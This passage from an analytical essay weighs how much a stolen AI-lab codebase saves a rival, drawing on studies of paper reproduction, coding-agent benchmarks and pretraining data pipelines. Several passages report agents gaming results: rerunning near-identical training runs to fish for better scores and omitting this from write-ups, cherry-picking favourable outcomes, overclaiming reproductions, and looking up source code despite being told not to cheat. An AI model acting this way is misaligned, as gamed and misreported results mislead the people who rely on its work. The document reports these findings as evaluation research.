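None of the studies above needed a stolen codebase. OpenAI had published the code that Engstrom and colleagues read. According to Li and colleagues, researchers reported in 2025 that vLLM and a common trainer give different probabilities with identical weights. By late 2026 the published remedies included capped importance sampling, kernels that always add in the same order, a more precise number format, and replaying the inference engine's choice of sub-networks in the trainer. Companies published some of this work themselves. Thinking Machines Lab released its kernels, and of the three people who traced the rounding, two work at ByteDance.

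A detail can also go unnoticed by everyone who has the code. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, found the same flaw in all six open training frameworks they examined. The trainer keeps precise FP32 weights but sends the inference engine a copy with each weight rounded to the nearest BF16 value. A weight of about 0.02 has to move by roughly 0.00006 before its copy changes, and at common settings one update moves it by at most about 0.000001. Its copy can therefore stay the same for 60 updates or more. In one model, less than 0.5% of the copied weights changed at each step. The usual checks for mismatch don't detect this because they compare two sets of probabilities that both come from the rounded weights.

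The remedy is to round up or down at random, with odds that make the copy correct on average. In 25 matched pairs of runs, it did better in 18, about the same in six and worse in one, with an average gain of 6.1 points. It takes one line in the code that exports the weights, but the trainer must also calculate its loss on the rounded copy. When one form of the new rounding was used without changing the trainer, accuracy fell to zero in all four long runs. Someone who copied the rounding line but missed the change to the trainer would therefore get worse results than someone who copied neither.

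Settings in separate parts of a codebase can interact in the same way. In *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) compared two ways of handling answers that reach the length limit: leaving them out of training and counting them as failures. When the inference engine picked only from the most probable tokens, leaving these answers out made the model's choices more predictable as training went on, while counting them as failures made its choices more random. Without that restriction, the two options gave indistinguishable results. An automated reviewer had already informally raised part of the underlying problem in a comment on a proposed change to the public framework TorchTitan. If AI tools can spot such problems in public code, secrets of this kind will probably not last as long as they used to.

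Publishing an implementation detail reduces how much a thief would save by stealing it. If a lab had fixed its rounding in early 2025, the fix would have been worth stealing then, but much less so by the end of 2026.

Nobody can count the details that outsiders haven't found, so we can't conclude that most such secrets leak out within a year or two. Training-inference mismatch was relatively easy to find because the flaws are in public software and show up on a handful of chips. The largest model in these experiments has 30 billion parameters. Outsiders would have much less evidence of a fault that appears only on a private cluster of many thousands of chips.

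Different teams also publish their fixes separately, after testing them on different models and engines. Anyone who wants to use several has to find out which ones work together, and a partial combination can fail badly, as when training collapsed with only half of the rounding fix applied. A leading lab's codebase contains a combination that the lab has already run at full scale, which may be worth more to a thief than any single trick.

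## Experiments on reproducing research with and without the authors' code

The work on PPO and rounding shows that a single line of code can matter, but it doesn't show how much someone learns from a whole program compared with a whole paper. The most direct way to find out is to have people, or AI agents that can write and run programs, try to reproduce published results with and without the authors' code.

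### One researcher and 255 papers

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) describes his attempts, begun between 2012 and 2017, to implement the methods in 255 machine learning papers. Many of the attempts were for a software library he maintained. He left out any paper whose code he had seen before succeeding, and he generally counted a success when his own program confirmed at least three quarters of the paper's claims. He succeeded with 162 papers, or 64%.

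Raff recorded 26 features of each paper, and ten were significantly related to whether he could reproduce it. Readability had the strongest relationship, but he measured it by how many times he had to read a paper before he had a full implementation, which is close to measuring success itself. Some of the other features are less subjective. Papers were more likely to be reproduced if they stated their hyperparameters (settings the experimenter chooses, such as the learning rate) or had more tables, and less likely if they had more equations per page. Terse step-by-step outlines of the algorithm were associated with failure, while very detailed outlines and no outline at all were both associated with success. Whether the authors had released their code made no significant difference, but this result doesn't show whether having the code helps, since Raff didn't read it.

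He never reproduced a paper that needed a computer cluster, although he had access to one. He suspects such papers leave out how the machines were connected and how jobs were scheduled, but he couldn't confirm it.

For 50 papers, Raff also wrote to the authors. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only one of the other 24. Among the 205 papers whose authors he didn't contact, he reproduced 139 (68%). Authors who reply may also write clearer papers, and a reply may have encouraged Raff to keep going. Still, a short exchange often seems to have supplied what the paper lacked.

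A thief can't ask the authors for help, but may not need to. From memory, Raff lists four main reasons for his failures: unclear notation, missing steps, gradients that the paper didn't work out, and missing hyperparameters or similar details. Anyone who writes a working program has to resolve all four, so for these gaps the code could provide much of the help that a reply from the author did.

These results depend on one man's skills and interests. Each attempt also counts only as a success or a failure, even though one success took him four and a half years of occasional effort. A rival who could reproduce a method only after four years would still save a great deal of time by stealing the code.

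*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) comes closer to testing the code itself, because the replicators used whatever the original researchers had shared. They started with 30 highly cited AI studies but dropped eight because they couldn't get the data or hardware. They fully or partly reproduced 86% of the studies that shared code and data, against 33% of those that shared only data. Poorly documented or incomplete code did as well as good code, whereas poorly documented data often led to failure. But the sample is tiny. There were 11 full or partial successes in all, so the 86% must be six studies out of seven.

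### Code that works before anyone understands it

Raff and Farris (2022), in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, argue that released code can delay understanding. Their main example is word2vec, a 2013 algorithm that turns words into lists of numbers so that words with similar uses get similar lists. Many researchers studied why it worked using the original program or direct translations of it, but it took six years for anyone to document publicly that the program's steps differ from those in the paper. Raff and Farris think that if the program had stayed private, other people's failed attempts to reproduce the results would have forced word2vec's creators to find and correct the mismatch.

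Their second example is Adam, a very widely used optimiser. Neither the paper nor the code explains where its default settings came from. People copied the defaults for years. Later researchers got much better results in some cases by changing one default and correcting how Adam handles weight decay, a method of keeping the weights small.

Raff and Farris call their paper an opinion paper and say they aren't sure how anyone could design a good experiment on the question. They also accept that sharing code probably speeds up the adoption of methods that work. Citation counts loosely fit this. *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* (Zhou, Brunke and colleagues, 2023) found that papers with code at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tended to be cited more.

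Their complaint is about the long-term health of a science, which doesn't concern a thief. Anyone who copied the word2vec program in 2013 got a working word2vec, while someone who carefully implemented the paper got something different. The delay in understanding matters only to a thief who wants to change the method, because that thief would be relying on a false account of it. Unexplained defaults like Adam's would also matter mostly to a thief who wanted to make changes.

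### Agents with less and less of the code

AI agents make it possible to run hundreds of such attempts under the same rules. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) gave agents 20 papers from ICML, another leading conference, and barred them from using the authors' code. The papers weren't complete enough to use alone, so the team added clarifications from the original authors to each one. The best agent met 21.0% of the weighted requirements. On three of the papers, people with machine learning PhDs reached 41.4% after 48 hours, counting only the best of three attempts.

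Those agents are now long out of date, but working from papers alone is still hard. *PAPERBENCHX* (UniPat AI, 2026) tested ten agents on 93 experiments from fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics. The agents had the paper, a description of the task and the right scientific software, but not the working procedure that an expert had prepared. The best agent, which used GPT-6 Astra, averaged 59% of the available marks but fully reproduced only 14% of the experiments. Seventy-one of the experiments were not fully reproduced by any agent, although an expert had got each experiment to run before it entered the test.

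Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025), in *From Reproduction to Replication*, varied how much code agents were given. They took the working code of four papers, deleted between one and five important functions of about 26 lines each, and asked agents to fill the gaps and rerun the experiments. The best agent passed 36.5% of the time with one function missing and 9.6% with two missing. Much of that drop is expected, because an agent with a 36.5% chance of writing each function correctly would get two right only about 13% of the time. Agents often managed fairly well without the paper when only one function was missing, apparently because the surrounding code contained much of the same information, but they needed the paper more as more functions were removed.

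The largest comparison, *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), sorted 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers into three tiers by what their authors had released. For each paper, the researchers chose the experiment that needed the least compute among those supporting its main claim. They then set the number the agent had to reach and a time limit of up to 96 hours on one H100 chip. Four agents tried each paper once. A separate language model checked the logs and outputs, ignoring the agents' claims of success. The agents claimed 128 reproductions, and the checker confirmed 73.

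| What the authors released | Papers | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Best agent in the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 34 | 41% | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 27% | 27% |
| Data only | 33 | 12% | 15% |

Across all four agents, 22% of attempts with code reproduced the result, compared with 10% of attempts without it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the strongest agent overall, though Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 did slightly better without code.

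We can't attribute the whole difference to the code, because researchers chose what to release and the papers weren't assigned to tiers at random. Researchers who publish everything may also write more careful papers, and those who publish no code may have built something more complicated. The tasks also differ, since running a finished model is easier than training one. The agents may also have seen some of the released code during training, which would raise their scores in the first two tiers. Comparing the second tier with the third comes closest to isolating the effect of the code. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from nine successes in 33 to four in 33 between those tiers, which could be chance. Its larger fall from the first tier to the third is unlikely to be chance.

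The agents mostly stopped because they thought they had finished or because they gave up, not because they ran short of computing. Failed attempts used 29% of their budget on average. On the papers with the largest budgets, the agents used 6.2% of the budget and succeeded once in 48 tries. In 63 of the 400 runs, the agent wrote its own version of the method and never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers, and 38 of those runs were on papers without code. In the successful runs where an agent had to rebuild a method, it checked its version before using much of its budget. Released code spares the user some of this checking, because someone has already got it to produce the right answer.

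But even DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed on 59% of the papers that came with everything. Some agents evaluated the wrong file when several had been released, and for seven papers the released settings contradicted the paper. Salunkhe and colleagues also left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, which lowers the success rates. Recent models have nearly solved CORE-Bench, an older test that asks agents to rerun code from papers already known to be reproducible. RECLAIM is harder because nobody had tidied the code or checked that it worked.

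### What the released code left out

*ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much tidying untidy code helps in reproducing a paper's results. The study used 36 ICML papers with public code. Five people, working separately with help from AI, first tried to reproduce the numbers in each paper's main results. The tasks were the 1,029 numbers for which their results agreed with the paper.

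An agent running Claude Opus 5 then prepared a package for each paper, with repaired code, a setup for installing the right software and data, launchers (scripts that start each experiment with the right settings and collect its result), and a guide explaining the choices. Four models attempted every task twice in fresh sessions, once with the paper and its original code and once with the paper and the package. Both conditions used the same papers, tasks and models, so this comparison avoids RECLAIM's main weakness. The table gives the average success rates over three rounds of the whole test.

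| Model | Original code | Prepared package | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.6% | 90.8% | 23.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 91.6% | 19.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.5% | 93.3% | 16.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.2% | 94.7% | 5.5 |
| Average | 76.4% | 92.6% | 16.2 |

The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 21.6 points with the original code to 3.9 with the packages. Opus 5 had been filling in missing details that the weaker models couldn't work out, so its advantage mostly disappeared once the packages supplied them. Opus 5 had built the packages itself, but it still did better with them in a new session because it didn't have to work everything out again.

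The team then tested Sonnet 5 on 287 of the tasks, removing one part of the package at a time. Success was 93.0% with the full package and 73.9% with none of the additions. Going back to the original code lowered success by 5.2 percentage points, removing the software setup by 4.5, removing the guide by 3.8 and removing the launchers by 3.1. These drops are fairly small because the remaining parts partly made up for the missing one.

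In another test, Sonnet 5 received the working folder from an earlier attempt by Opus 5, with its scripts and logs but no result files or guide. It succeeded on 81.2% of the tasks, so having the folder raised its success rate by about seven percentage points. Organising and explaining such work added roughly another 12 points, though the folder and the package came from separate runs.

The case studies show what had been missing. One paper's code gave all 10,000 test images the same label without any error message. Gemini measured a loss of 8.898 with that code and 2.288 with the package, close to the published 2.303. Another paper left out how to combine four measurements, and the released code had no program for it. Sonnet 5 added them and reported 60, when the right answer was their average, 15. In a third case, Opus 5 restored the model design described in the paper but kept the batch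 size and learning rate from the released files, which belonged to a different version. In a fourth, Sonnet 4.6 couldn't find a set of software versions that would work together on an H100.

The original researchers must have known most of these things, or had a file that dealt with them, but left them out of the released code, probably because they never needed to include them. Raw code leaves out this know-how, but it isn't the kind that Naur thought impossible to write down. An agent recovered it from the paper, the code and some trial runs, without speaking to the authors, and a thief could do the same. Model fees were about $140 per paper, and computing was extra.

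The test favours know-how of this kind because it excludes the cases where people failed. The 36 papers originally supplied 1,463 numbers. For 183 of them, the human results disagreed with the published value, and for another 186, missing files, software conflicts or faults in the code stopped the experiment. Some of these excluded numbers may depend on things that only the authors know. Across the four models in one round of testing, the packages turned 813 failures into successes, but they also turned 136 successes into failures, and two papers accounted for nearly half of those new failures.

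Papers and their code also seem to disagree often. An automated comparison of the papers with their code listed 238 contradictions, including a learning rate ten times higher in the code than in the paper. Nobody has checked the list by hand, but it suggests that word2vec was not a rare case. Wang and colleagues told their agents to follow the paper whenever the two conflicted. A thief would do better to follow the code, which is more likely to have produced the results.

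### Social science with and without code

Two studies of social science give a rough comparison outside machine learning. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two AI agents the original data and code from 54 papers. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the individual results right, and every tested result right for 78.0% of the papers. Giving it the paper as well raised its score on individual results by only 1.1 points. Claude Code fixed missing software packages and file paths that existed only on the researcher's computer. The other agent, Codex, often couldn't make such fixes and got 62.1% of the results right.

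In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents the data and a description of the methods for 48 papers, but not the code. The best agent got the direction of an effect right 91% of the time, and over 80% of its estimates were within the original's margin of error. But no agent earned the top grade, for differences of no more than about 2%, on more than about a fifth of the papers.

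The studies used different papers and different scoring, so the gap between their results is only suggestive. The cause of the errors is more informative, and Kohler and colleagues attribute the largest share to details missing from the papers, although human reviewers confirmed only 33 of the 49 causes they checked. For example, one paper didn't say which number stood for Democrats in its data, and an agent guessed 100 when the answer was 200. One line of the original code would have shown the correct number. The agents still got the general finding right without the code, because a regression is a standard procedure. Similarly, a rival lab could probably get the rough benefit of a training method from a good description, and would need the code mainly for exact settings.

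### From a published paper to a stolen codebase

The experiments above are much smaller than the work of a leading lab. The social science packages averaged 5,599 lines of code, while Megatron-LM alone has about 269,000. RECLAIM's largest budget was 96 chip-hours, and even Hugging Face's main training run for SmolLM3, a small model, took nearly 3,000 times as much. Raff failed to reproduce any of the papers that needed a cluster, so success on small experiments may not carry over to large ones.

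Published research is also easier to understand than private software. A paper explains one idea, and its authors want readers to follow it. The agents in these tests had public data, and in most of them a paper or a description of the method. A thief might have code for a dozen connected systems, with data stored elsewhere and nothing to explain how they fit together. AI agents may also be less use on private code. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), every agent did worse on more recent papers, possibly because the models had seen less about them in training, and a private codebase would be less familiar still. (Developers can train agents to fill in missing details, so this handicap may shrink.)

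Other differences favour the thief. Researchers often write code for one paper and then abandon it. A lab's engineers run the same training framework every day, and new staff must be able to use it. A lab's codebase therefore probably contains much of what the ReproBridge packages added, such as tested code, fixed software versions and scripts that start each job. A thief who took the whole repository would get these, but would still have to replace their links to the lab's internal services.

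In most of these experiments, someone without the code could at least read the paper. Leading labs publish no paper on many of their methods, so their code may be worth more, relative to what an outsider can read, than any of these results suggest. It may also be worth less, because a thief may already have a public method that is nearly as good. Success rates in reproduction tests also don't measure how many months the code would have saved.

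All these studies also test only whether someone can reproduce a known result, which is closest to running stolen code or adapting it slightly for new machines. None of them tested whether someone could develop the code further, which is where Naur expected strangers to do worst. In many of them, the correct answer was also available. An agent whose loss came out at 8.898 could have compared it with the 2.303 in the paper and known that something was wrong. A thief who trains a new model with stolen code has no such number to check against, unless the theft included the lab's experiment logs.

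## Tests of AI coding agents on unfamiliar code

Stealing code saves the effort of writing equivalent software, minus the effort of getting the stolen code to work. AI agents reduce both, because they can write equivalent software without the stolen code and can also work out what stolen code does and repair whatever breaks. Nobody has measured both kinds of effort for the same software, so any comparison has to use results from separate tests.

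### Changing code that someone else wrote

Agents can often get a stranger's research code running, as ReproBridge and RECLAIM showed, but a thief will usually also want to change it. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked 15 graduate students to add features to 3,818 lines of a sports web application they had never seen. The students worked for half an hour without help, then half an hour with GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. With Copilot, they finished the first part of the job in about half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, up from 4.2.

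The students did not understand the code better with Copilot. On a 15-point quiz about the application, they averaged 7.9 without Copilot and 7.3 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first answer, then scored 5 on the quiz. Everyone used Copilot second, so practice probably explains some of the extra speed, although *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025) had reported similar gains. Practice should also have raised the quiz scores, so the lack of improvement is more striking.

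On average, the students who did better on the quiz switched from writing code back to reading it 10.8 times, compared with 2.3 times for the rest. Engineers who want to understand a stolen codebase may have to spend some of the time an assistant saves them on reading the code.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that developers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them, according to an article about METR's research. The developers used tools from early 2025 on projects they already knew well, so the result is weak evidence of how people would do with current agents on code they don't know.

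Private company code is the closest match to stolen code, because models can't have seen it in training. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested agents on ten tasks, such as correcting bills and calculating taxes, in private codebases licensed from businesses. The changes often involved several connected services, and the agents had to follow each company's own conventions. The best of eight combinations of model and software, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. Ten tasks are very few, and Specific Labs designed and ran the test itself. Still, a thief who gave an agent similar jobs should expect many failures and would need some way to spot them.

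The victim's own tests would help with that, if the thief copied them too. But *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents modernise 21 real codebases, points out that agents can write code to fit any tests they can see. A careful thief would hide some of the stolen tests from the agent and use them to check its work.

Agents have also improved training code, at least on a small scale. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible. Fable added new ideas to the fastest existing program. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not, so they started from an older program and got most of their gains by shortening its training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. The agents were extending other people's code, but that code was public, and they could time each change to see whether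 it helped. Changes to a large training framework often have effects that nobody can measure until much later.

### Rebuilding a program without its source

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* (2026), a benchmark developed with METR, tests whether agents can rebuild a program without access to its source code or the internet. The agent gets documentation and some example tests, and it can run the original program any number of times. The new program must give exactly the same output as the original on every test, including the roughly one-third that the agent never sees.

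Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. The best rebuilt versions failed one of 2,001 tests, so strictly they didn't pass. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. Opus 4.7 led the benchmark at its release with 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* (2026), though every model failed on the most complex programs. The leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, according to a passage quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026).

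Nearly all of the 25 programs are public, and models have probably seen many of them in training. Epoch AI checked for memorisation and found that agents rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on others they had partly memorised. Memorisation therefore doesn't explain most of the results, though it may have helped.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) set a similar task and found much worse results. It tested nine models on 200 programs with a median length of 8,635 lines, and no model passed every test for even one program. Opus 4.7, which rebuilt gotree, passed at least 95% of the tests for only 3% of the programs.

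| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Can the agent run the original? | Yes | Yes |
| Can the agent see any of the tests? | Yes, about two thirds | No |
| Model fees for Opus 4.7 | $251 for gotree | $3.81 on average |

The programs differ too, but the tests and the effort probably explain much of the gap. Opus 4.7 averaged 93 calls per program in ProgramBench, where the limit was 1,000 steps. With no failing tests to show what was still wrong, it seems to have stopped early, like many of the agents in RECLAIM.

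If that is right, tests and documentation are now more useful to a thief. For some programs, someone who stole a working copy, the manual and the tests, but no source code, could now have an agent write a replacement in days. Guarding its source code closely therefore protects a lab less than it thinks if it leaves its test suites on a shared drive.

The source is still useful even to someone who has the program. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with internet access for four models, which they told not to cheat. A panel of nine AI judges flagged between 20% and 36% of the tasks for the three stronger models, mostly because the agent had looked up the original source. (The judges often disagreed, so these figures are rough.)

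An honest rival of an AI lab has less to work with than the agents in either benchmark, because it can't run the lab's private training framework and observe its output. It can still specify exactly what a deduplication tool or a data loader should do, and agents should make such programs much cheaper to build. But nobody can write an exact specification for a good data mix, because the difficulty is in finding out which mix is good. MirrorCode therefore shows that ordinary software is getting cheaper to build, but this was probably already the least valuable part of the codebase. The trend is likely to continue, since researchers have begun to build environments for training agents to reproduce programs, as in *ProgramGym* (2026).

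### Working out what a paper leaves out

A rival can also start from a published paper and have an agent work out what the paper leaves out. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* describes the company Inherent's attempt to train such an agent. The company's task collection, Replica, contains 310 tasks from 100 papers. Each task hides one figure from a paper's results, and the agent has an hour and a seventh of an H200-class chip to run the experiment and draw the figure. That is often too little computing power for the full experiment, so the agent has to design a smaller version that still tests the paper's claim. A language model grades the work using criteria written for that task.

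Inherent used reinforcement learning on 242 of the tasks to train Faraday, a model with 27 billion parameters that hands much of the programming to GPT-5.5. The other 68 tasks come from scientific fields Faraday hadn't trained on, and it beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone on 60% of them. Its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. The team also rewrote GPT-5.5's instructions over 24 rounds to include lessons from its failures, but this made little difference.

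In one of the training tasks, a small network wouldn't train properly, and the coding agent started setting the network's weights by hand to produce the right output. Faraday stopped it and found a training recipe that worked. GPT-5.5 on its own steered the network towards the answer and then picked a favourable result. Knowing which shortcuts defeat the purpose of an experiment is close to what people usually mean by tacit knowledge, and Faraday acquired some of it through practice, without contact with the people who wrote the papers.

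The gain is modest, though, and the grading is uncertain. On tasks chosen because two automated graders disagreed, the rankings of human experts agreed only weakly with each other (0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) and even less with the grader's (0.19). The grader also gives high scores to faithful small versions of an experiment, so a high score doesn't mean the agent recovered the original settings. The agents also had internet access and could have looked up things that a lab would keep private.

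*Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) describes a narrower test, in which agents tried to replicate four papers without the original code. Across 12 separate runs, the agents matched all 158 of the claims they recorded. But they chose which claims to record and what would count as a match, and numerical accuracy varied between runs.

### Inventing a training method

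If a lab hasn't published its methods, a rival that wants to match them without theft has to invent its own. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents can do that. They chose a recent training technique, SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization), in which a model teaches itself using its previous mistakes. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, 3,000 hours of chip time each to find a method that beat a strong existing one.

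On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But its method slowed training considerably, and some of the gain came from steps the rules didn't allow. After correcting for both, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%. Sol also seems to have copied earlier methods rather than found a new one. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol's write-up omitted them. A thief who asked an agent to improve a stolen training framework could get a similarly misleading report, and would need someone experienced enough to recognize the problem.

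Owen and Bye then looked at models that did have information about SDPO. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably been trained on the paper, and Fable 5 was given the paper's text in another experiment. None matched the published result. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several bad experiments, even though the method works.

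This is the test's most telling result about the value of code, because the models had the idea and plenty of computing power but still fell short in carrying it out. Working code for SDPO would presumably have closed some of the gap, but the test compared models with and without the paper, so nobody knows how much. The result also covers only one method.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied broader research skills in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers and asked some of the papers' authors to review the agents' work. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model fees, and chips for experiments.

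The agents did all the engineering the research needed. They ran hundreds of experiments, and one agent worked out that a missing directory was making four rented machines crash repeatedly. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agents' own software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Before the test, nine of the 11 collaborators who responded expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

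The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents started with sensible ideas, similar to their own, but the agents then dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing course. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways when the team repeated one of the tests.

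Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own answers to the same questions. Newer models may do better, although *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on tasks from Epoch's own work.

The way these agents failed suggests that experiment logs could be especially valuable to a thief who relies on agents, though nobody has tested this. An agent that gives up on a good idea too soon, as Fable 5.1 did with SDPO, would benefit from a record showing that the idea eventually worked and how long it took.

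### Whether agents supply the missing theory

Naur thought that newcomers to a program could make changes that worked but couldn't tell which ones suited its design. Agents have gone beyond such local repairs. An agent that rebuilds 16,000 lines without seeing the source has to devise a structure for the entire program, so it must have some grasp of how the parts fit together. That gives it a workable theory of the program, though not the one the original programmers had.

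We know much less about whether anyone could build on the resulting code. The models in ProgramBench tended to put everything into a single file with long functions, unlike the people who wrote the originals. Kirgis and colleagues could rerun all their agents' results with a single script, but found the code scattered across many folders, which they note is also common among academics. Neither team asked anyone to extend the programs afterwards. These tests also last only days, while Naur's compiler lost its structure over about ten years.

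Agents seem to be more reliable on work that a program can check. When there is an exact output to match or a time to beat, they can learn enough about unfamiliar software to do what its original programmers could do with their theory of it. They are unreliable at deciding which experiments matter or when to abandon an approach, so a thief's own engineers would have to make those decisions. The division between these two kinds of work is an inference from separate tests, and Faraday's results suggest that training can shift it.

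### Weak and strong thieves

Suppose building the software oneself takes B months and making a stolen copy work takes C. If agents cut those times by the fractions b and c, the net saving from theft changes by

cC − bB

Theft saves work only if building a codebase takes more work than putting a stolen copy to use. In that case, agents that cut both by the same percentage shrink the saving. Theft becomes more valuable only if agents cut the work on the copy by a larger percentage than the work of building.

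For a strong thief, that is nearly impossible. In the earlier example, Firm A needed only three months to adapt the stolen framework, so agents could shorten that work by three months at most. If agents also cut the 15 months Firm A would need to build its own framework by 20%, that would save three months too and cancel out the gain. Any larger cut would make the theft worth less than before.

A newcomer with little experience might need almost as long to get a stolen copy working as to build its own system. The time theft saves is the difference between the two, so a small change in either can alter it a lot. The figures below are invented and assume that agents halve the work of adapting a copy for both firms. They also assume that agents cut building time by 40% for Firm A, whose staff can direct them well, but by only 20% for the newcomer.

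| Invented example, in months | Build | Adapt the copy | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A without agents | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| Firm A with agents | 9 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Newcomer without agents | 30 | 28 | 2 |
| Newcomer with agents | 24 | 14 | 10 |

The increase in the newcomer's saving depends on the assumed percentages. If agents halved both the time it needs to build a system and the time it needs to get a stolen copy working, its saving would fall from two months to one. But the tests give some reason to think that the cuts would be uneven. Agents are best at fixing software conflicts and crashing machines, which are the problems that stop an inexperienced team from using a copy. Building a good system from nothing also requires many decisions about what to try, and the newcomer's staff couldn't make up for the agents' poor judgement there. This has been thinly tested, but the likelier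 outcome is that agents currently make theft more useful to weak thieves and less useful to strong ones.

Both kinds of thief would still avoid repeating the computation behind the victim's experiments. As ordinary software gets cheaper to write, more of a codebase's value will lie in the settings and records those experiments produced.

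## What published pretraining data pipelines reveal about stored know-how

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of general text. The software that prepares this text has many settings chosen by experiment. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) notes that companies often treat these methods as "closely guarded trade secrets", so this section again relies on open pipelines.

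### Testing data by training on it

The main experiment is the data ablation, in which engineers train small models that are identical except for their data, give them all the same tests, and keep the version of the data that produced the best model. Penedo and colleagues, who built the FineWeb dataset at Hugging Face, used models with 1.71 billion parameters. They trained two models on different random samples of each version and averaged the scores to reduce the effect of chance. Most tests of filters used 28 billion tokens per model, and some later checks used 350 billion. The team trained over 70 models, which took about 80,000 H100 hours.

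The team collected more than 50 statistics about web pages, such as average line length, and compared them on a good dataset and a bad one. The comparison produced 16 candidate rules for deleting pages, and the team kept three. One deletes any page where 12% or less of the lines end in punctuation. Together the three rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average test score by about 1%.

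All this work appears in the finished code as three rules, with thresholds of 0.12, 0.1 and 0.67. Someone who copies the code gets those rules but no record of the 13 rejected ones, just as someone who copies Olmo's code gets no record of the overlap schemes its engineers left out.

Small tests are useful only if their results hold for larger models. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, ran 416 experiments on a public collection of 240 trillion tokens. They compared ten ways of preparing the data at several model sizes. Scores from 7-billion-parameter models had a correlation of 0.84 with scores from models with about 400 million parameters, and 0.98 with scores from 2.8-billion-parameter models. The team also found that human judgements of quality were little help in picking good training data. Much of this know-how therefore differs from tacit knowledge, because it consists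 of measurements more than taste, and measurements are easy to store in a file.

### From web pages to unique text

A pipeline first has to extract the main text from each page and discard menus and advertisements. Common Crawl supplies ready-made text, but the DataComp-LM models did worse when trained on it. On a scale where 0 means guessing and 100 is perfect, they scored 20.7 with the ready-made text, 24.5 with text extracted by a program called Trafilatura, and 24.1 with text from a similar program, Resiliparse. The team chose Resiliparse because it ran eight times as fast as Trafilatura.

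The AI company Reflection wrote its own extractor for Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, because public ones often damage or drop mathematics and code. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection's PDF reader also rejects any image more than 200 times as long as it is wide, because one such image makes the whole batch fail.

Language identification comes next. Three of these projects use public classifiers built with fastText, a simple, fast text-sorting program, but they require different scores to keep a page as English: at least 0.65 for FineWeb, above 0.5 for the newer dataset CuraWeb, and 0.3 for NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) say in *Nemotron-CC* that they didn't test every part of their pipeline and could probably improve language identification.

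Rule-based filters then delete pages that look like junk. Many pipelines use thresholds first published for an older model, Gopher, which work badly on technical pages because these contain many symbols and few ordinary words. Reflection tested the usual rules on its finished technical web data and found that they would have removed 80–88% of it. Li, Zhou and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan (2026), in *CuraWeb*, checked each rule on sample pages, then dropped five rules and loosened three. For example, they lowered the minimum alphabetic ratio from the usual 0.8 to 0.26. The revised rules kept about 87% of the pages, compared with about a third under the old rules.

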